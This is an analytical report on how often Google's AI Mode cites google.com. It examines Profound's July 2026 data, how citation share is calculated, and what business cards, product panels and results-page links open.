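# How often Google's AI Mode cites Google: the July 2026 data and what they measure

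## AI Mode and how it cites its sources

In July 2026 Profound, a company that sells tools for tracking how brands appear in AI search, reported that google.com had become the second most cited domain in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. The domain's share of citations had grown 8.4-fold between 15 April and 30 June, almost entirely through links to business and product cards that Google hosts.

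AI Mode answers a question in generated text with links, whereas an ordinary Google search returns a ranked list of pages. People can type a question, speak it or upload an image, then ask follow-up questions in the same conversation. They reach it through a button in the search bar, through the Google app or at google.com/ai. The answer fills the screen, with a box underneath for the next question, and the page looks more like a chatbot than a list of search results. Google first offered AI Mode in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers, according to *Understanding Google’s AI Mode*, a running history by SE Ranking, another seller of tracking tools. Google launched it in the US in May 2025, and by that October it was available in more than 200 countries and territories.

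AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its ordinary results, are a separate feature. Users don't ask for them. Google shows one when it expects the summary to add something to the list of links, and often it shows none. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, a guide for site owners, the two features may use different models and techniques, so their answers and links vary. A count of citations in one therefore can't be used as a count for the other. The press does put them side by side, though. Search Engine Journal's *Google Is AI Mode’s No. 2 Cited Domain, Data Shows*, for example, sets Profound's finding next to a 2025 figure for AI Overviews.

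In May 2026 Google joined AI Overviews and AI Mode into what it calls one seamless experience, which has made the boundary between them harder for users to see. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) describes how a question leads to a results page with an AI Overview, and a follow-up question leads from there into AI Mode.

AI Mode's usage looks larger when measured by users than by share of searches. A year after the US launch, Mohan (2026), a Google vice president, reported in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* that AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users worldwide, that queries were more than doubling every quarter, and that they were three times as long as traditional searches. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* gives Google's figure for AI Overviews as over 2.5 billion. The analytics company Similarweb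 counts searches instead of people. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, reports that AI Mode made up 6.8% of the searches in Similarweb's dataset in October 2026.

These figures are compatible, because someone who opens AI Mode once in a month counts as a monthly user even if nearly all of their searches are ordinary ones. If Similarweb's dataset resembles Google's traffic as a whole, which is uncertain, Profound's finding concerns a part of Google Search that a great many people use but that still handles a small minority of searches.

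### One question, step by step

Google documents the broad stages AI Mode goes through to answer a query such as "best Italian restaurant near me for a group", but very little of the detail. Outsiders have inferred some of the rest.

The model begins with what Google calls query fan-out. Google's help page describes this as dividing a question into subtopics and searching for each one simultaneously across multiple data sources. For the restaurant question, one search might look for Italian restaurants in the neighbourhood, another for places that take large bookings, and a third for reviews by people who went as a group. These searches are hypothetical, because Google doesn't show users or site owners which searches a question triggers.

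The closest to direct evidence comes from a different product, Google's Gemini chatbot app. *How Gemini searches and chooses its citations* (2026), by the search consultancy RESONEO, draws on 76,450 conversations that people had shared publicly from the app. The shared files preserved 222,753 Google searches that the model had run. When a user asked a question, 84% of the resulting searches were not phrased as questions, and the typical length fell from twelve words to eight. Across the whole set, 37% of searches added a year that the user hadn't mentioned, though by October 2026 that share was down to 15%. Roughly one in four searches named a brand, person or place that wasn't in the question, according to a hand-checked estimate. The median number of searches per exchange fell from four in the first months of 2026 to two from June onward.

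The general pattern, in which the model turns a sentence into a few short keyword searches, seems to carry over to AI Mode, since it fits what Google says about fan-out. The percentages may not. RESONEO warns that the shared conversations are mostly about news and culture and that its findings need checking on shopping questions. The models also differ. Search runs on Gemini 4 Carbon, while the Gemini app received a sibling model, Gemini 4 Argon, in October. After that change, the searches in the saved conversations were mostly just the user's own words. Restaurant and shopping questions still produced real rewrites in RESONEO's tests, so the firm suspects that they pass through a separate mechanism. A separate mechanism for places and products would be very relevant to the rise in google.com citations, but so far it is a guess about a neighbouring product, based on a handful of live tests.

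Next, AI Mode retrieves web pages and facts that Google already stores about places and products. A page can appear as a supporting link only if Google has indexed it and may show a snippet of it in ordinary search, and Google sets no further technical requirement. Google's *New ways to interact with information in AI Mode* credits its local and shopping answers to the company's own information about businesses and to the Shopping Graph, a database of more than 45 billion product listings, of which Google updates more than 2 billion every hour. So the answer to the restaurant question could use both a local newspaper's list of good Italian places and Google's own record of a restaurant's opening hours. Google doesn't say which sources it consults for which kind of question, or how it weighs a stored fact against a web page.

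The model then writes the answer. Google says little about this stage, only that AI Mode "brings those results together" and that users get a set of web links instead when confidence in the answer's quality is too low. Google also acknowledges that AI Mode may misinterpret a page or miss its context, and advises people to click through and check anything important in more than one place.

AI Mode adds links last, or perhaps while it writes the answer. Google says its models identify more supporting pages "while responses are being generated", which lets it show a wider set of links than a classic search would. If the model finds some pages while writing, then the links aren't all pages it started with. This matters for anyone who counts citations, because a link might mark the page a sentence came from or a page the system matched to the sentence afterwards. Google's description fits both,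 and an outsider who sees only the finished answer can't tell them apart.

For adults who have switched on history and personalised recommendations, AI Mode draws on their earlier searches and their activity in Google Maps. Two people on the same street who search for restaurants "near me" can therefore get different results. A tracker, meaning a company or tool that runs many queries through AI search and records which sites it cites, has no such history, so the answers it gets are presumably closer to those a user with no history would see.

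### Where the links appear

An AI Mode answer can show links in the text beside the sentence or bullet point they relate to, in a panel at the right of the screen on a computer, or in a list at the end. A restaurant's name can also open a card, which is a Google-hosted panel about the restaurant, without the user leaving the answer. Goodwin, in *Google is AI Mode’s No. 2 most-cited domain*, describes these cards as inline panels that a person sees before reaching the restaurant's own website. Questions that compare products or ask for specifications can bring up a similar panel about a product.

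Google has changed this layout often. In April 2025 it was testing replacements for the small paperclip icons that had marked links until then. It later added more links in the text, with short notes on why a reader might want to click them, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates links in AI Mode and expands Web Guide test*. SE Ranking dates that change to December 2025. Links still tended to cluster at the end of an answer or in source panels until spring 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google adds 5 outbound link features to AI Mode and AI Overviews*.

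On 6 May 2026, another Google vice president, Budaraju (2026), announced a larger revision in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*. More links would appear right next to the relevant text. Answers would include previews of forum and social media discussions, with the name of the creator or community. Many answers would end with suggestions for further reading. Labels would mark links from a user's news subscriptions, and on a computer, hovering over a link would show a small preview.

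That date falls three weeks into the period that Profound measured. The redesign added links, which affects the citation count, but in the form that Google described, it probably didn't produce the jump by itself. The examples in the announcement lead to outside websites, such as a cycling guide and a government passport page. More links of that kind would have lowered google.com's share, so the cards need a separate explanation.

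Google changed the links again in the autumn, after the period Profound studied. *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026), the October announcement, promised clearer links and more context about sources. *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* (Gangwar, 2026) describes still more links in the text, placed higher up, along with thumbnails on the links at the end and wider use of the carousels that show news coverage of a developing topic. Google was also testing a separate section for official websites at the top of an AI Mode answer. If that test became permanent, a restaurant's or manufacturer's own site might get citations it wouldn't have had in June. Any figure for AI Mode's citations therefore needs a date, and a comparison across several months partly reflects changes in page design.

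### A link is not always a source

Readers who are used to footnotes will expect a citation to show where a claim comes from. Some links in AI Mode do this, or nearly do, but others serve a different purpose, as Google openly acknowledges.

The clearest case is the list of suggestions at the end of an answer. In Budaraju's example, the question is how cities have added green space. The answer covers the benefits of urban greening, then a section for further exploration links to pages about a restored stream in Seoul and the High Line park in New York. Those pages are for readers who want to learn more, and the answer could be complete and correct without them.

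Links inside the text can be just as loosely related to the claims beside them. In another of Budaraju's examples, an answer about cycling the California coast has a bullet point on daily mileage, with a link beside it to a blog post with training suggestions. The post may well mention daily distances, but Google presents it as help with training, and a reader who clicked to verify the mileage might not find it. The answer to the restaurant question can also include links for carrying out a task. SE Ranking reports that in August 2025 Google began letting some US subscribers use AI Mode to search for an available table across several booking platforms, with a link straight to the booking page, which confirms only that the table is available.

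In at least one Google product, the Gemini app, a citation can point to specific supporting words, so it would be wrong to treat the links as decoration. RESONEO could trace citations in the app to particular passages attached to particular statements, and a third of those passages began in the first tenth of the page's text. Outsiders can't see whether AI Mode keeps a similar record, and a tracker that collects links from finished answers doesn't capture it.

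Trackers generally don't try to draw the distinction. For example, Promptwatch's *Google AI Overview Citation Share* (2026), which covers AI Overviews rather than AI Mode, counts links in the text and links in the side panel together. Trackers use *citation* to mean any link they record in or beside an answer, whether or not it supports a statement there, and the rest of this report uses the word the same way.

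### Domains, subpaths and shares

The *domain* is the part of a web address that names the site, such as google.com. The *subpath* is whatever comes after it, and trackers use it to sort the links to one domain by type. Profound found product panels at addresses beginning google.com/search? and business cards at addresses beginning google.com/searchviewer/. The product panel label is rough, since Google's ordinary results pages are also at google.com/search.

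Trackers count citations by domain, so they credit a card about a restaurant to Google because its URL begins with google.com, even though the card shows the restaurant's details. Citations of YouTube, which Google owns, don't add to google.com's total because YouTube has its own domain.

*Citation share* is the number of citations that point to one domain, divided by all the citations collected. Suppose an answer recommends four restaurants and has six links, all to newspapers, forums and the restaurants' own sites. Google.com's share is zero. If Google then links each restaurant's name to a card on google.com and changes nothing else, the answer has ten links and google.com's share is 40%. The outside sites' share falls from 100% to 60%, although they still have all six of their links. If the four card links had instead replaced four of the original six, google.com's share would be about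 67%, and the outside sites would have lost four links. Google.com's share rises in both cases, so telling them apart requires the number of links as well as the percentages.

The percentage also depends on the denominator. The software company Ahrefs divides by the citations of the most cited sites only. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in Google AI Mode (November 2026)* (Ong, 2026) ranks google.com first on that measure, at 23.4%. None of these percentages measures clicks. As Search Engine Journal points out, citation share describes what AI Mode links to, and a person can read the whole answer and choose a restaurant without opening any of the links.

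## What the July 2026 report measured and found

Profound's report is a chart and a few hundred words of text, much of it advice for companies that appear on Google's cards. Profound attributes nearly all of google.com's 8.4-fold rise to the subpaths for business cards and product panels. It doesn't say in the text how much each subpath contributed or which domain stayed ahead of google.com.

Profound analysed more than 32 million instances of google.com/searchviewer/, the address of the business cards. It concluded that most of the change was in industries with mostly local customers, and named hospitality and travel, home services, restaurants and dining, real estate, and healthcare. This is plausible, since someone looking for a plumber or a dentist wants the hours, location and reviews that a card displays. But Profound gives no figure for any of these industries, so we can't tell whether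 the change was much larger in some than in others.

The report offers less evidence on products. Profound says that questions about comparisons, compatibility or specifications increasingly bring up a product panel instead of a link to a shop, but it doesn't give the number of panels or the product categories. It also sees the panels as an early sign of the Universal Commerce Protocol, Google's standard for purchases inside AI Mode. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Is Citing More Google-Hosted Pages*, that link is Profound's interpretation and Google hasn't confirmed it.

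### Who Profound is

James Cadwallader and Dylan Babbs founded Profound in New York. Its software tracks how often AI systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini mention a brand, then recommends changes, such as publishing new web pages and social posts or approaching particular media outlets (Goldman, 2025, *Profound raises $35M as Sequoia backs its ambitious bid*). By February 2026 the company had more than 700 enterprise customers, including Target and Walmart, and investors valued it at $1 billion (Lazarus, 2026, *As AI threatens search, Profound raises $96 million*).

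Profound therefore gains when marketers worry about AI answers, and its July report ends with a list of things for them to do. This is a good reason to be wary of the report's stronger language, such as "most disrupted" for the five sectors, but a weaker reason to doubt the count. Profound's *Interpret Answer Engine Insights* explains that customers can see a ranking of the most cited domains in their own dashboards, so some would probably notice if google.com hadn't climbed at all.

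### How citation share works

Profound's glossary also defines citation share as one source's citations divided by all citations. Google.com's share rises whether Google adds cards or replaces other links with them, as in the restaurant example, but it can also rise without any new cards. Suppose a tracker asks AI Mode 100 questions, ten of them about local businesses, and every answer has ten links, for a total of 1,000 citations. Each local answer includes one Google card, and no other answer links to google.com, so google.com has 10 of the 1,000 citations, or 1%. The table shows four ways its share could reach 10%.

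| What changes | Links to google.com | All links | Citation share | Answers with a google.com link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 of 100 |
| Google adds ten cards to each local answer | 110 | 1,100 | 10% | 10 of 100 |
| Google replaces the nine outside links in each local answer with cards | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 10 of 100 |
| Google cuts every answer to one link and keeps the card in local answers | 10 | 100 | 10% | 10 of 100 |
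| The tracker asks 100 local questions, and Google changes nothing | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 of 100 |

These cases affect the owner of a restaurant's website very differently. If Google adds cards, outside sites keep all 990 of their links. If the cards replace outside links, those sites lose 90. If Google cuts links, outside sites lose 900, and google.com's percentage rises even though it gains no links. In the last row, Google has done nothing.

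Two of these explanations are unlikely to account for most of the increase Profound found. Cuts alone could raise a share 8.4-fold only if about 88% of all links disappeared, but Google announced more links in the middle of the period. A change in the mix of questions could do it alone only if questions that bring up cards became 8.4 times as large a part of Profound's set within eleven weeks, which Profound would presumably have mentioned.

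A smaller shift in the mix could still have contributed, because citations vary widely by subject. *Is YouTube the Most Cited Domain in Google AI Overviews?* (Moraru, 2026) reports that in a later Profound study, YouTube appeared in 45.91% of answers about consumer electronics and 3.02% of answers about casual dining.

A change in Profound's tracking software could also produce a jump. Business cards open as panels within the answer, and if the software had started recording them as citations partway through the period, google.com's share would have risen without any change by Google. Nothing in the report suggests this happened, but Profound doesn't say its collection method stayed the same.

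So Google most likely added cards, replaced outside links with cards, or did both. Profound's text doesn't give the link counts that would show which.

### Share of citations and share of answers

The last column of the table shows the proportion of answers with at least one google.com link. In the second row, google.com's share of links rises tenfold while that proportion stays at 10%, because all the new cards go into answers that already had a google.com link. If Google instead put one new card in each of the 100 answers, google.com would again have 110 links out of 1,100, but it would appear in every answer.

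The two measures also differ a lot in real data. Profound's later study, published on 24 November 2026, ranked YouTube first in AI Mode with 7.68% of citations, but it appeared in 27.42% of answers. Moraru points out that headlines often use the larger figure, which isn't a share of citations.

The July report gives only the change in citation share, so the 8.4-fold rise could mean that cards spread to many more answers, or that answers which already had cards got more of them. The second could easily happen with local questions. If an answer recommends eight restaurants and each name opens its own card, that answer produces eight google.com citations. Profound does calculate the percentage of answers in which a customer's brand appears, which it calls a visibility score, according to its *Answer Engine Insights Overview*. The text of the July report doesn't include an equivalent percentage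 for Google's cards.

Other companies use the term *citation share* differently, or at least less clearly. Similarweb's *What Is AI Citation Share and Why Does It Matter for GEO?* introduces it as a percentage of AI responses, then in the same sentence describes it as a share of all citations. Readers can compare two companies' figures only if they know which measure each company calculated.

### What an 8.4-fold rise hides

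Profound's text gives neither google.com's starting share of citations nor its final one, so readers can't tell from the ratio how large the share became. The same ratio would take google.com from 0.1% of citations to 0.84%, which few people outside the industry would care about, or from 5% to 42%, which would make Google's own pages nearly half the links in AI Mode.

Google.com's share of citations must have started at or below 11.9% (100 ÷ 8.4), because no share can exceed 100%. The report implies that google.com ranked second at the end of June. If so, it had at most half of all citations then, and its starting share was at most about 6%. The 6% limit may not hold if the ranking is instead an average over the whole period.

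The real starting share was probably much lower still. In Profound's November study, which covered August to October, YouTube led AI Mode with 7.68% of citations, so google.com must have been at or below that level by then. If the leading domain in June had a similar share, google.com began the period at no more than about 0.9% and ended it at no more than 7.68%. This estimate is rough because the November study covered only English-language questions in the US, and the leader's share in June may have been quite different. The rise would still be substantial, at up to seven citations in every hundred, but google.com would be far from dominating the links in AI Mode.

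The Japanese news site Gigazine gives a total of 1.44 billion citations for the July study. That number isn't in the text of Profound's report, which gives only a count of 32 million searchviewer instances. Gigazine may have taken it from the chart, but the text doesn't explain what it covers. If it is the total for AI Mode over the same period, and each instance is one citation, business cards made up about 2.2% of citations on average. That would fit a rise from under 1% to several per cent, but Profound hasn't confirmed either assumption, so the figure adds only a little support.

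Other trackers' figures can't supply the missing starting share. SE Ranking's *Is Google stealing your clicks in AI Mode?* put google.com at 17.42% of citations earlier in 2026, and 8.4 times that would be 146%. According to PPC Land, the search-data company SISTRIX had google.com in second place in July 2025, with 7.41%. Multiplying that by 8.4 gives 62%, which is too high for second place. Unless google.com's share fell sharply before 15 April, these companies must be collecting different links, asking different questions or both. Google.com's second place was also not new by SISTRIX's count, though it may have been new by Profound's.

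The ratio is slightly ambiguous. Profound writes that the share "increased(8.4x)", which most readers will take to mean that the final share was 8.4 times the first. Read strictly, an increase *of* 8.4 times would make the final share 9.4 times the first and lower the maximum possible starting share from 11.9% to 10.6%. Profound also doesn't specify whether it compared two single days or averages over longer periods. If it compared single days, an unusually low figure on 15 April would exaggerate the increase. Lazarus reports that Profound's own research found that up to 90% of the sources in AI answers can change over time.

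### What else Profound left out

The July report's most important omission is where its prompts came from. Profound doesn't say whether it used its customers' prompts, a separate set meant to represent the public's searches, or a mixture. Customers choose their own brand, competitors and topics when they set up Profound's software, which then runs each prompt once a day on each AI system. If the report uses these prompts, the answers reflect what large companies want to know about themselves. And if several hotel chains had signed up in May, the proportion of local questions would have risen, and so would google.com's share.

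The same gap affects the five sectors. A sector can account for many of the 32 million instances because its answers contain many cards or because Profound asks about it often. To show that restaurants changed more than, say, law firms, Profound would need to compare cards per answer in each sector before and after. It may have made this comparison, but the report doesn't include it.

The 32 million figure counts instances of cards, including daily repeats, not businesses or searches by real people. If a prompt brings up the same dentist's card every day from 15 April to 30 June, that card is counted 77 times. Goodwin ties the figure to this eleven-week period, which would make it more than 415,000 instances a day. Even a sample that large can be unrepresentative, and the questions used to produce it are unknown.

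Profound doesn't name the countries either, although its software can break down a brand's visibility by region. In *Google.com has become AI Mode's No. 2 most-cited domain*, Fernandez (2026) advises businesses in Thailand and warns them that any Thai figure would be invented. A figure for any other country, including the US, would also be invented.

Profound also doesn't state in its report whether it counts every link to a domain or counts each domain once per answer. Microsoft states in Microsoft Clarity's *Understand Your Influence in AI Answers* that it counts every citation of a domain's pages, including several within one answer. The choice could affect google.com more than most domains, because a newspaper might have one relevant article on Italian restaurants while Google has a separate card for each restaurant. For an answer with eight cards, the first method would record eight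 google.com citations and the second would record one.

Some of this would have been easy to include. Profound's November study of YouTube gave the dates, country, language, number of AI systems, share of citations and share of answers. The same details for google.com would have let readers work out how big the July finding was.

### From a share of links to a claim about visits

The trade press picked up the report in mid-July, and some of the coverage changed what it measured. Goodwin's article for Search Engine Land opens with the statement that AI Mode "increased citations to google.com by 8.4x". Profound reported a rise in google.com's *share* of citations, and the two can diverge. In the invented example, google.com's share always grows tenfold, while the number of its citations grows elevenfold, tenfold or not at all. If Google's May redesign raised the total number of links, google.com's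 citations grew by more than 8.4 times. (Search Engine Land belongs to Semrush, which sells its own tools for tracking AI answers, as the site discloses.)

Fernandez makes the same substitution, with "citation volume" in place of share, and also calls the searchviewer address the URL pattern behind AI Mode. That would make the 32 million instances a sample of all of AI Mode, but in Profound's report they are only business cards. The article is otherwise more careful than most. Fernandez stresses that the numbers come from one vendor over one short period, that Google hasn't confirmed them, and that the analysis didn't measure lost revenue.

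The claim that goes furthest beyond the data is Profound's own. It tells companies that people who ask AI Mode about their industry or products are "no longer being sent to your homepage". To support this, Profound would have to show that AI Mode used to send people to companies' homepages and has now stopped, but the report doesn't count links to companies' own sites, before or after. If an answer used to give a restaurant's name as plain text and now attaches a card to it, the card hasn't replaced a link.

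Even a fall in links to homepages wouldn't show that fewer people visit companies' sites, because some people never clicked the old links and others may still reach a company's site after seeing its card. Profound allows for this elsewhere in the report, saying that winning a click now takes "one more step" and that customers see reviews before deciding whether to visit the company's site. That milder claim is more believable, though the data don't measure it either.

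Search Engine Journal did distinguish links from visits, and added that appearing on a card does not guarantee clicks or sales. But it also argued that the pattern puts pressure on publishers and brands, because the citation goes to Google's page "instead of an outside site". This again assumes that the cards replaced links to outside sites, when they may have been added alongside them.

A direct test would follow the same questions over time, count the links to companies' own sites, and compare that count with the clicks those sites received. Profound's July report had no click data. Google only began showing site owners their clicks from AI Mode in Search Console, its free reporting tool, about five months later, according to *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026).

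## What a google.com citation opens

A google.com citation in an AI Mode answer can open a card about a business, a panel about a product, a page of search results, or another Google service such as Flights. From most of these, people can reach an outside website with one more click, though it can take more. On some product panels, people can now buy the product without visiting the shop's website.

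### Business cards

The business cards come from Google Business Profile, the free listing a business keeps on Google Search and Maps. They appear mostly when someone is looking for a local business, even if the question doesn't name a place. For *AI Mode research*, an early SE Ranking study, Khromova (2025) ran 10,000 US keywords through AI Mode on 20 June 2025 and found that it often adapted its answer to the searcher's location when the query gave none. Links to business profiles appeared in 902 of the 9,734 answers. There were 6,824 such links, an average of about 7.6 in each of those 902 answers.

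Clicking a card opens a panel on the right of the screen with the business's address, phone number, reviews and photos. Brad Wetherall, who used to lead Google teams responsible for Business Profile, similarly writes in BrightLocal's *AI Has Made Google Business Profile and The Knowledge Panel Your New Homepage* that a link to a business in AI Mode opens its profile instead of its website. If the profile includes a website link, people can reach the site from the answer in two clicks. Khromova describes a slower route, in which a "More about" button at the bottom of the panel opens Google's results for the business's name, so reaching the website takes three clicks. Some people won't need the website, because the card gives them enough information to call or visit the business.

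By September 2026, users could also go from ordinary search into an AI chat. *Google Local Knowledge Panel Now An AI Overview* (Schwartz, 2026) describes business panels in search labelled "AI Overview", with a "Show more" button that leads into a chat like AI Mode's. Someone could therefore go from AI Mode to a business card, then to a results page and back into a chat, without leaving Google.

The business owner supplies the hours, category, description and list of services. Customers write the reviews, and both the owner and customers can add photos. The owner can correct the hours if they're wrong, but can't rewrite an inaccurate review, only reply to it.

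### Product panels

Profound says product panels appear mostly for comparisons and similar questions, but its text doesn't include an example. DataForSEO sells search results in machine-readable form, and its *Shopping Results in Google AI Mode and AI Overview* (2025) reproduces part of an AI Mode answer about running shoes. One link is for an Asics shoe sold by Sports Direct at £110, down from £134.99, and rated 4.8 out of 5 by about 4,000 people. Another is for a Saucony shoe at £130, sold by Saucony itself. Both links go to google.com and mention "more prices", which suggests that the panel behind them lists other sellers. The user would open the panel, pick a seller and arrive at a shop on the second click.

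The prices come from product feeds, which are lists of products, prices and stock that shops upload to Google's Merchant Center. Google combines the feeds in its Shopping Graph, which had grown to more than 60 billion listings by October 2026, according to *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube* (Rijo, 2026).

Profound tells companies that these cards contain "your data", which is only partly true for a manufacturer. If Sports Direct's price for the Asics shoe is wrong, Sports Direct has to correct it. Asics can change its own feed and website, but not a retailer's offer or a buyer's rating.

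Some of these links may also be ads. DataForSEO calls the shoe listings shopping ads and says Google takes them automatically from shops' existing campaigns. SerpApi's *Google AI Mode API*, a guide from a competing data company, shows a similar link to a bag of coffee but lists it under shopping results and doesn't call it an ad. Profound doesn't separate paid listings from unpaid ones. If its product panels include both, part of the rise in google.com citations could come from shops buying more ads or from Google showing more of them.

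### Links to more search results

In February 2026, SE Ranking found that most google.com citations in its sample opened ordinary search results in a panel to the right of the answer. Khromova had found no such citations eight months earlier.

*Google's AI Search Results Love to Refer You Back to Google* (WIRED, 2026) describes AI Mode's answer to a question about what to pay attention to during the 2026 Oscars. The answer linked the titles of films such as *Sinners* and *One Battle After Another*, and all 17 of its hyperlinks opened Google results in a sidebar. Three buttons at the ends of paragraphs led to other companies' websites. Google described the links to its own results as shortcuts for likely follow-up questions, which fits the film titles fairly well.

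It's less clear which other questions bring these links up. SE Ranking found google.com citations most often in answers about travel, entertainment and property, but those figures combine every type of google.com link. A travel answer could have many because it names a lot of hotels, each with its own business card.

Reaching an outside site normally takes two clicks, one to open the results and one to choose a page, but it can take more. Danny Goodwin, the editorial director of Search Engine Land, told WIRED that he had followed Google links to a results page where the only option was another Google search, and that he still didn't get his answer.

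The results come from pages Google has crawled. A site's owner can correct a page, but the correction reaches the results only after Google crawls the page again, which Google says can take several days to several months. The owner can't decide whether the page appears in the results.

Users may be able to recognise these links before they click. According to Silverchair's *Google's AI Mode* (2025), a dotted underline in an AI Overview marks a link to a Google product or a new search. Google has redesigned its links several times since, so the dotted underline may no longer be reliable.

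### Support pages, flights and hotels

The remaining google.com links are few. In June 2025, Khromova counted 137 links to Google Travel, which covers flights and hotels, and a handful to Google Finance, among 122,617 links of all kinds. SE Ranking's February list also includes Google Support, the company's help pages.

Google Support is unusual among these destinations because Google writes the content about itself. When someone asks how to recover a Google account, a help page is the original source, which only Google can correct, and there may be no reason to continue to another site. Flights and hotel pages are more like product panels, since the fares and room prices come from other companies and the user normally books with one of them. Google is trying to remove that last step for hotels, and announced in May 2026 that people would be able to book from inside AI Mode (*How we're helping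 retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features*, 2026).

### One address, several destinations

Product panels and ordinary results pages share the address google.com/search?, which Profound used as its label for the panels. The settings after the question mark, called parameters, determine what the user sees.

| Start of the address | Parameters after it | What opens |
|---|---|---|
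| google.com/search? | q=, followed by the search words | An ordinary results page |
| google.com/search? | ibp=oshop and prds=, with numbers that identify a product | A product panel |
| google.com/search? | udm=50 and q= | An AI Mode page |
| google.com/searchviewer/ | Profound gives none | A business card, according to Profound |

The product pattern appears in DataForSEO's shoe links, SerpApi's coffee link and SearchApi's *Google Product Page API Documentation*, where the panel for a PlayStation 5 has a description, a rating and a count of 6,052 reviews. SerpApi's *Google Product API* has an example from 22 September 2026, so the pattern was in use before and after the period Profound studied. The AI Mode pattern comes from SerpApi's *Google Ask AI Mode API*, which records the suggested questions Google puts on some results pages.

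Profound's product panels and SE Ranking's results-page links may partly be the same links under two names. SE Ranking sorted google.com links into results pages, Business Profiles, Support, Flights and other Google properties, with no separate category for product panels. Profound named product panels but not results pages, even though SE Ranking had found results pages to be the most common google.com destination only two months before Profound's period began. Either those links had become rare by April, or Profound's software didn't collect them, or Profound counted some of them as product panels.

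I'd expect the last of these to explain at least some of the gap if Profound labelled every google.com/search? link the same way. A link to the results for *Sinners* would then count as a product panel. Profound may have been more careful, since it describes the kinds of product question that bring up the panels, which suggests that somebody looked at examples. But Profound doesn't explain in its text how it separated panels from results pages, or whether it did.

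The opposite mistake, with SE Ranking counting product panels as results pages, probably affects fewer links. Google.com made up about half of all citations in SE Ranking's travel and entertainment answers, and few of those questions would be about products for sale. SE Ranking also says the links opened typical search results, though checking what opens isn't a perfect test. *Bonus rant 4 the new padded room of the internet*, from the personal newsletter Unstructured Data, describes two product links with Google's logo beside them and says each essentially ran another Google search. Another person might have called the same destination a product panel.

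The two companies may also have collected different links. SerpApi's sample answer puts the coffee link in a list of shopping results, separate from the web pages that the text cites. A tracker that counted only the cited pages would miss all the product panels that a tracker counting every link would include.

The full addresses would settle most of this. Profound could count how many of its google.com/search? links contain ibp=oshop and prds=, and SE Ranking could do the same for its results-page links. If either company kept only the beginnings of the addresses, it could rerun a sample of the same questions, click the links and record what opens, although Google may have changed the answers since. Until one of them does this, Search Engine Journal's conclusion that the growth was mostly in cards, not links to results pages, depends on Profound's labels being right.

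The difference matters to outside sites because a product panel leads mainly to shops selling that product, while a results page can also lead to a review, a forum or the manufacturer.

The searchviewer label is easier to trust, because Profound ties it to one type of card and names five sectors where people look for local businesses. But Profound doesn't say how it checked that all 32 million instances were business cards.

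Google has also occasionally sent people to outside sites through addresses that begin with google.com/goto?url=. The marketing news site DesignRush reports that other observers saw these addresses in ordinary search results, though its own test found direct links. A tracker that identified sources only by domain would count such a link as a Google citation even if it led to a newspaper, for example. This is unlikely to have affected Profound's main finding, because the redirects begin differently from the two address types Profound attributes the rise to.

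### What businesses can change

Businesses have a fair amount of control over the facts on their cards, but less over whether a card appears. Search Engine Journal calls the cards a lever built from data that businesses control. That is right for a restaurant's opening hours, but too optimistic for its reviews or for a manufacturer whose products other companies sell.

In the BrightLocal article, Wetherall advises choosing a precise category, such as "Mexican Restaurant", completing every field even when the answer is no, and adding real photos often. He also recommends a steady supply of reviews that mention specific services. He thinks a review that mentions emergency dental work in Tampa is more useful than "Great service" because Google's models take details from the text.

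Wetherall's evidence is that an AI Overview repeated two phrases from a business's profile word for word, "a reputation for winning big" and "majority female-owned". This shows that an owner's text can end up in a Google answer, but not that the business appeared more often as a result. Wetherall also now runs a company that helps businesses with their profiles. The example is slightly worrying for users, because "a reputation for winning big" is the sort of boast a law firm makes, and Google's summary repeated it as information.

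Profound gives similar advice. It warns that people will quickly leave a card with missing fields or old photos and choose a competitor, and that unanswered reviews make a card less credible. Both claims are plausible, but Profound offers no data on how people behave once a card is open.

Shops can influence product panels mainly through their feeds. In May 2026 Google announced that retailers worldwide could add what it calls conversational attributes, which describe a product in the way people ask about it. It also announced a tool that compares a brand's visibility in Google's AI products with that of similar brands. PPC Land's *Google Business Profile in Gemini now works for multi location accounts* reports that Google has tied eight feed attributes to AI features including AI Mode, but that feed specialists had to piece the list together because Google never announced the eight as a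 group. In its guide for site owners, Google simply advises them to keep their Business Profile and Merchant Center information up to date.

### Where the cards go wrong

The simplest error is an outdated card. If a restaurant starts closing on Mondays and the owner forgets to change the profile, AI Mode may send people there when it's closed. The owner can fix this directly.

Errors in the text of the answer are harder to fix, because that text can draw on other websites. In August 2026 Search Engine Journal warned that AI answers about a local business may use an outdated directory with last year's hours, an old article, or a competitor's page that describes the business in the competitor's terms. Google doesn't document how it chooses between sources that disagree, so a correct card could appear beside a sentence with the wrong hours. The owner would then have to find the outdated page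 and ask whoever runs it to correct it. Search Engine Journal advises businesses to put their hours and services on their own websites in plain text that matches their listings. This should help, but it doesn't guarantee that Google will use the business's website as its source.

Google does check some of what businesses submit. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, lists a Google crawler meant to verify the links businesses provide. But a link can work even when the hours listed next to it are out of date.

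Prices can go out of date too. Based on Google's earlier figures for the Shopping Graph's size and update rate, updating every listing once would take about 22 hours. Google presumably refreshes popular products more often and obscure ones less, so some prices could be older than that. A shopper wouldn't find out until they reached the retailer's website.

Like listings in any online directory, cards can also contain fake reviews or describe businesses that don't exist. I don't know how common these problems are in AI Mode. Neither Profound nor SE Ranking tested whether the cards it counted were accurate, so their citation counts would include any false listings.

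### The Universal Commerce Protocol

Profound connects the product panels with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that lets an AI system buy from a shop without a custom connection to that shop. Google launched UCP on 11 January 2026 with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of fifty AI services and fifty shops, which would need 2,500 separate connections without a shared standard. Under UCP, each shop publishes one profile, and each AI service needs one program to read them.

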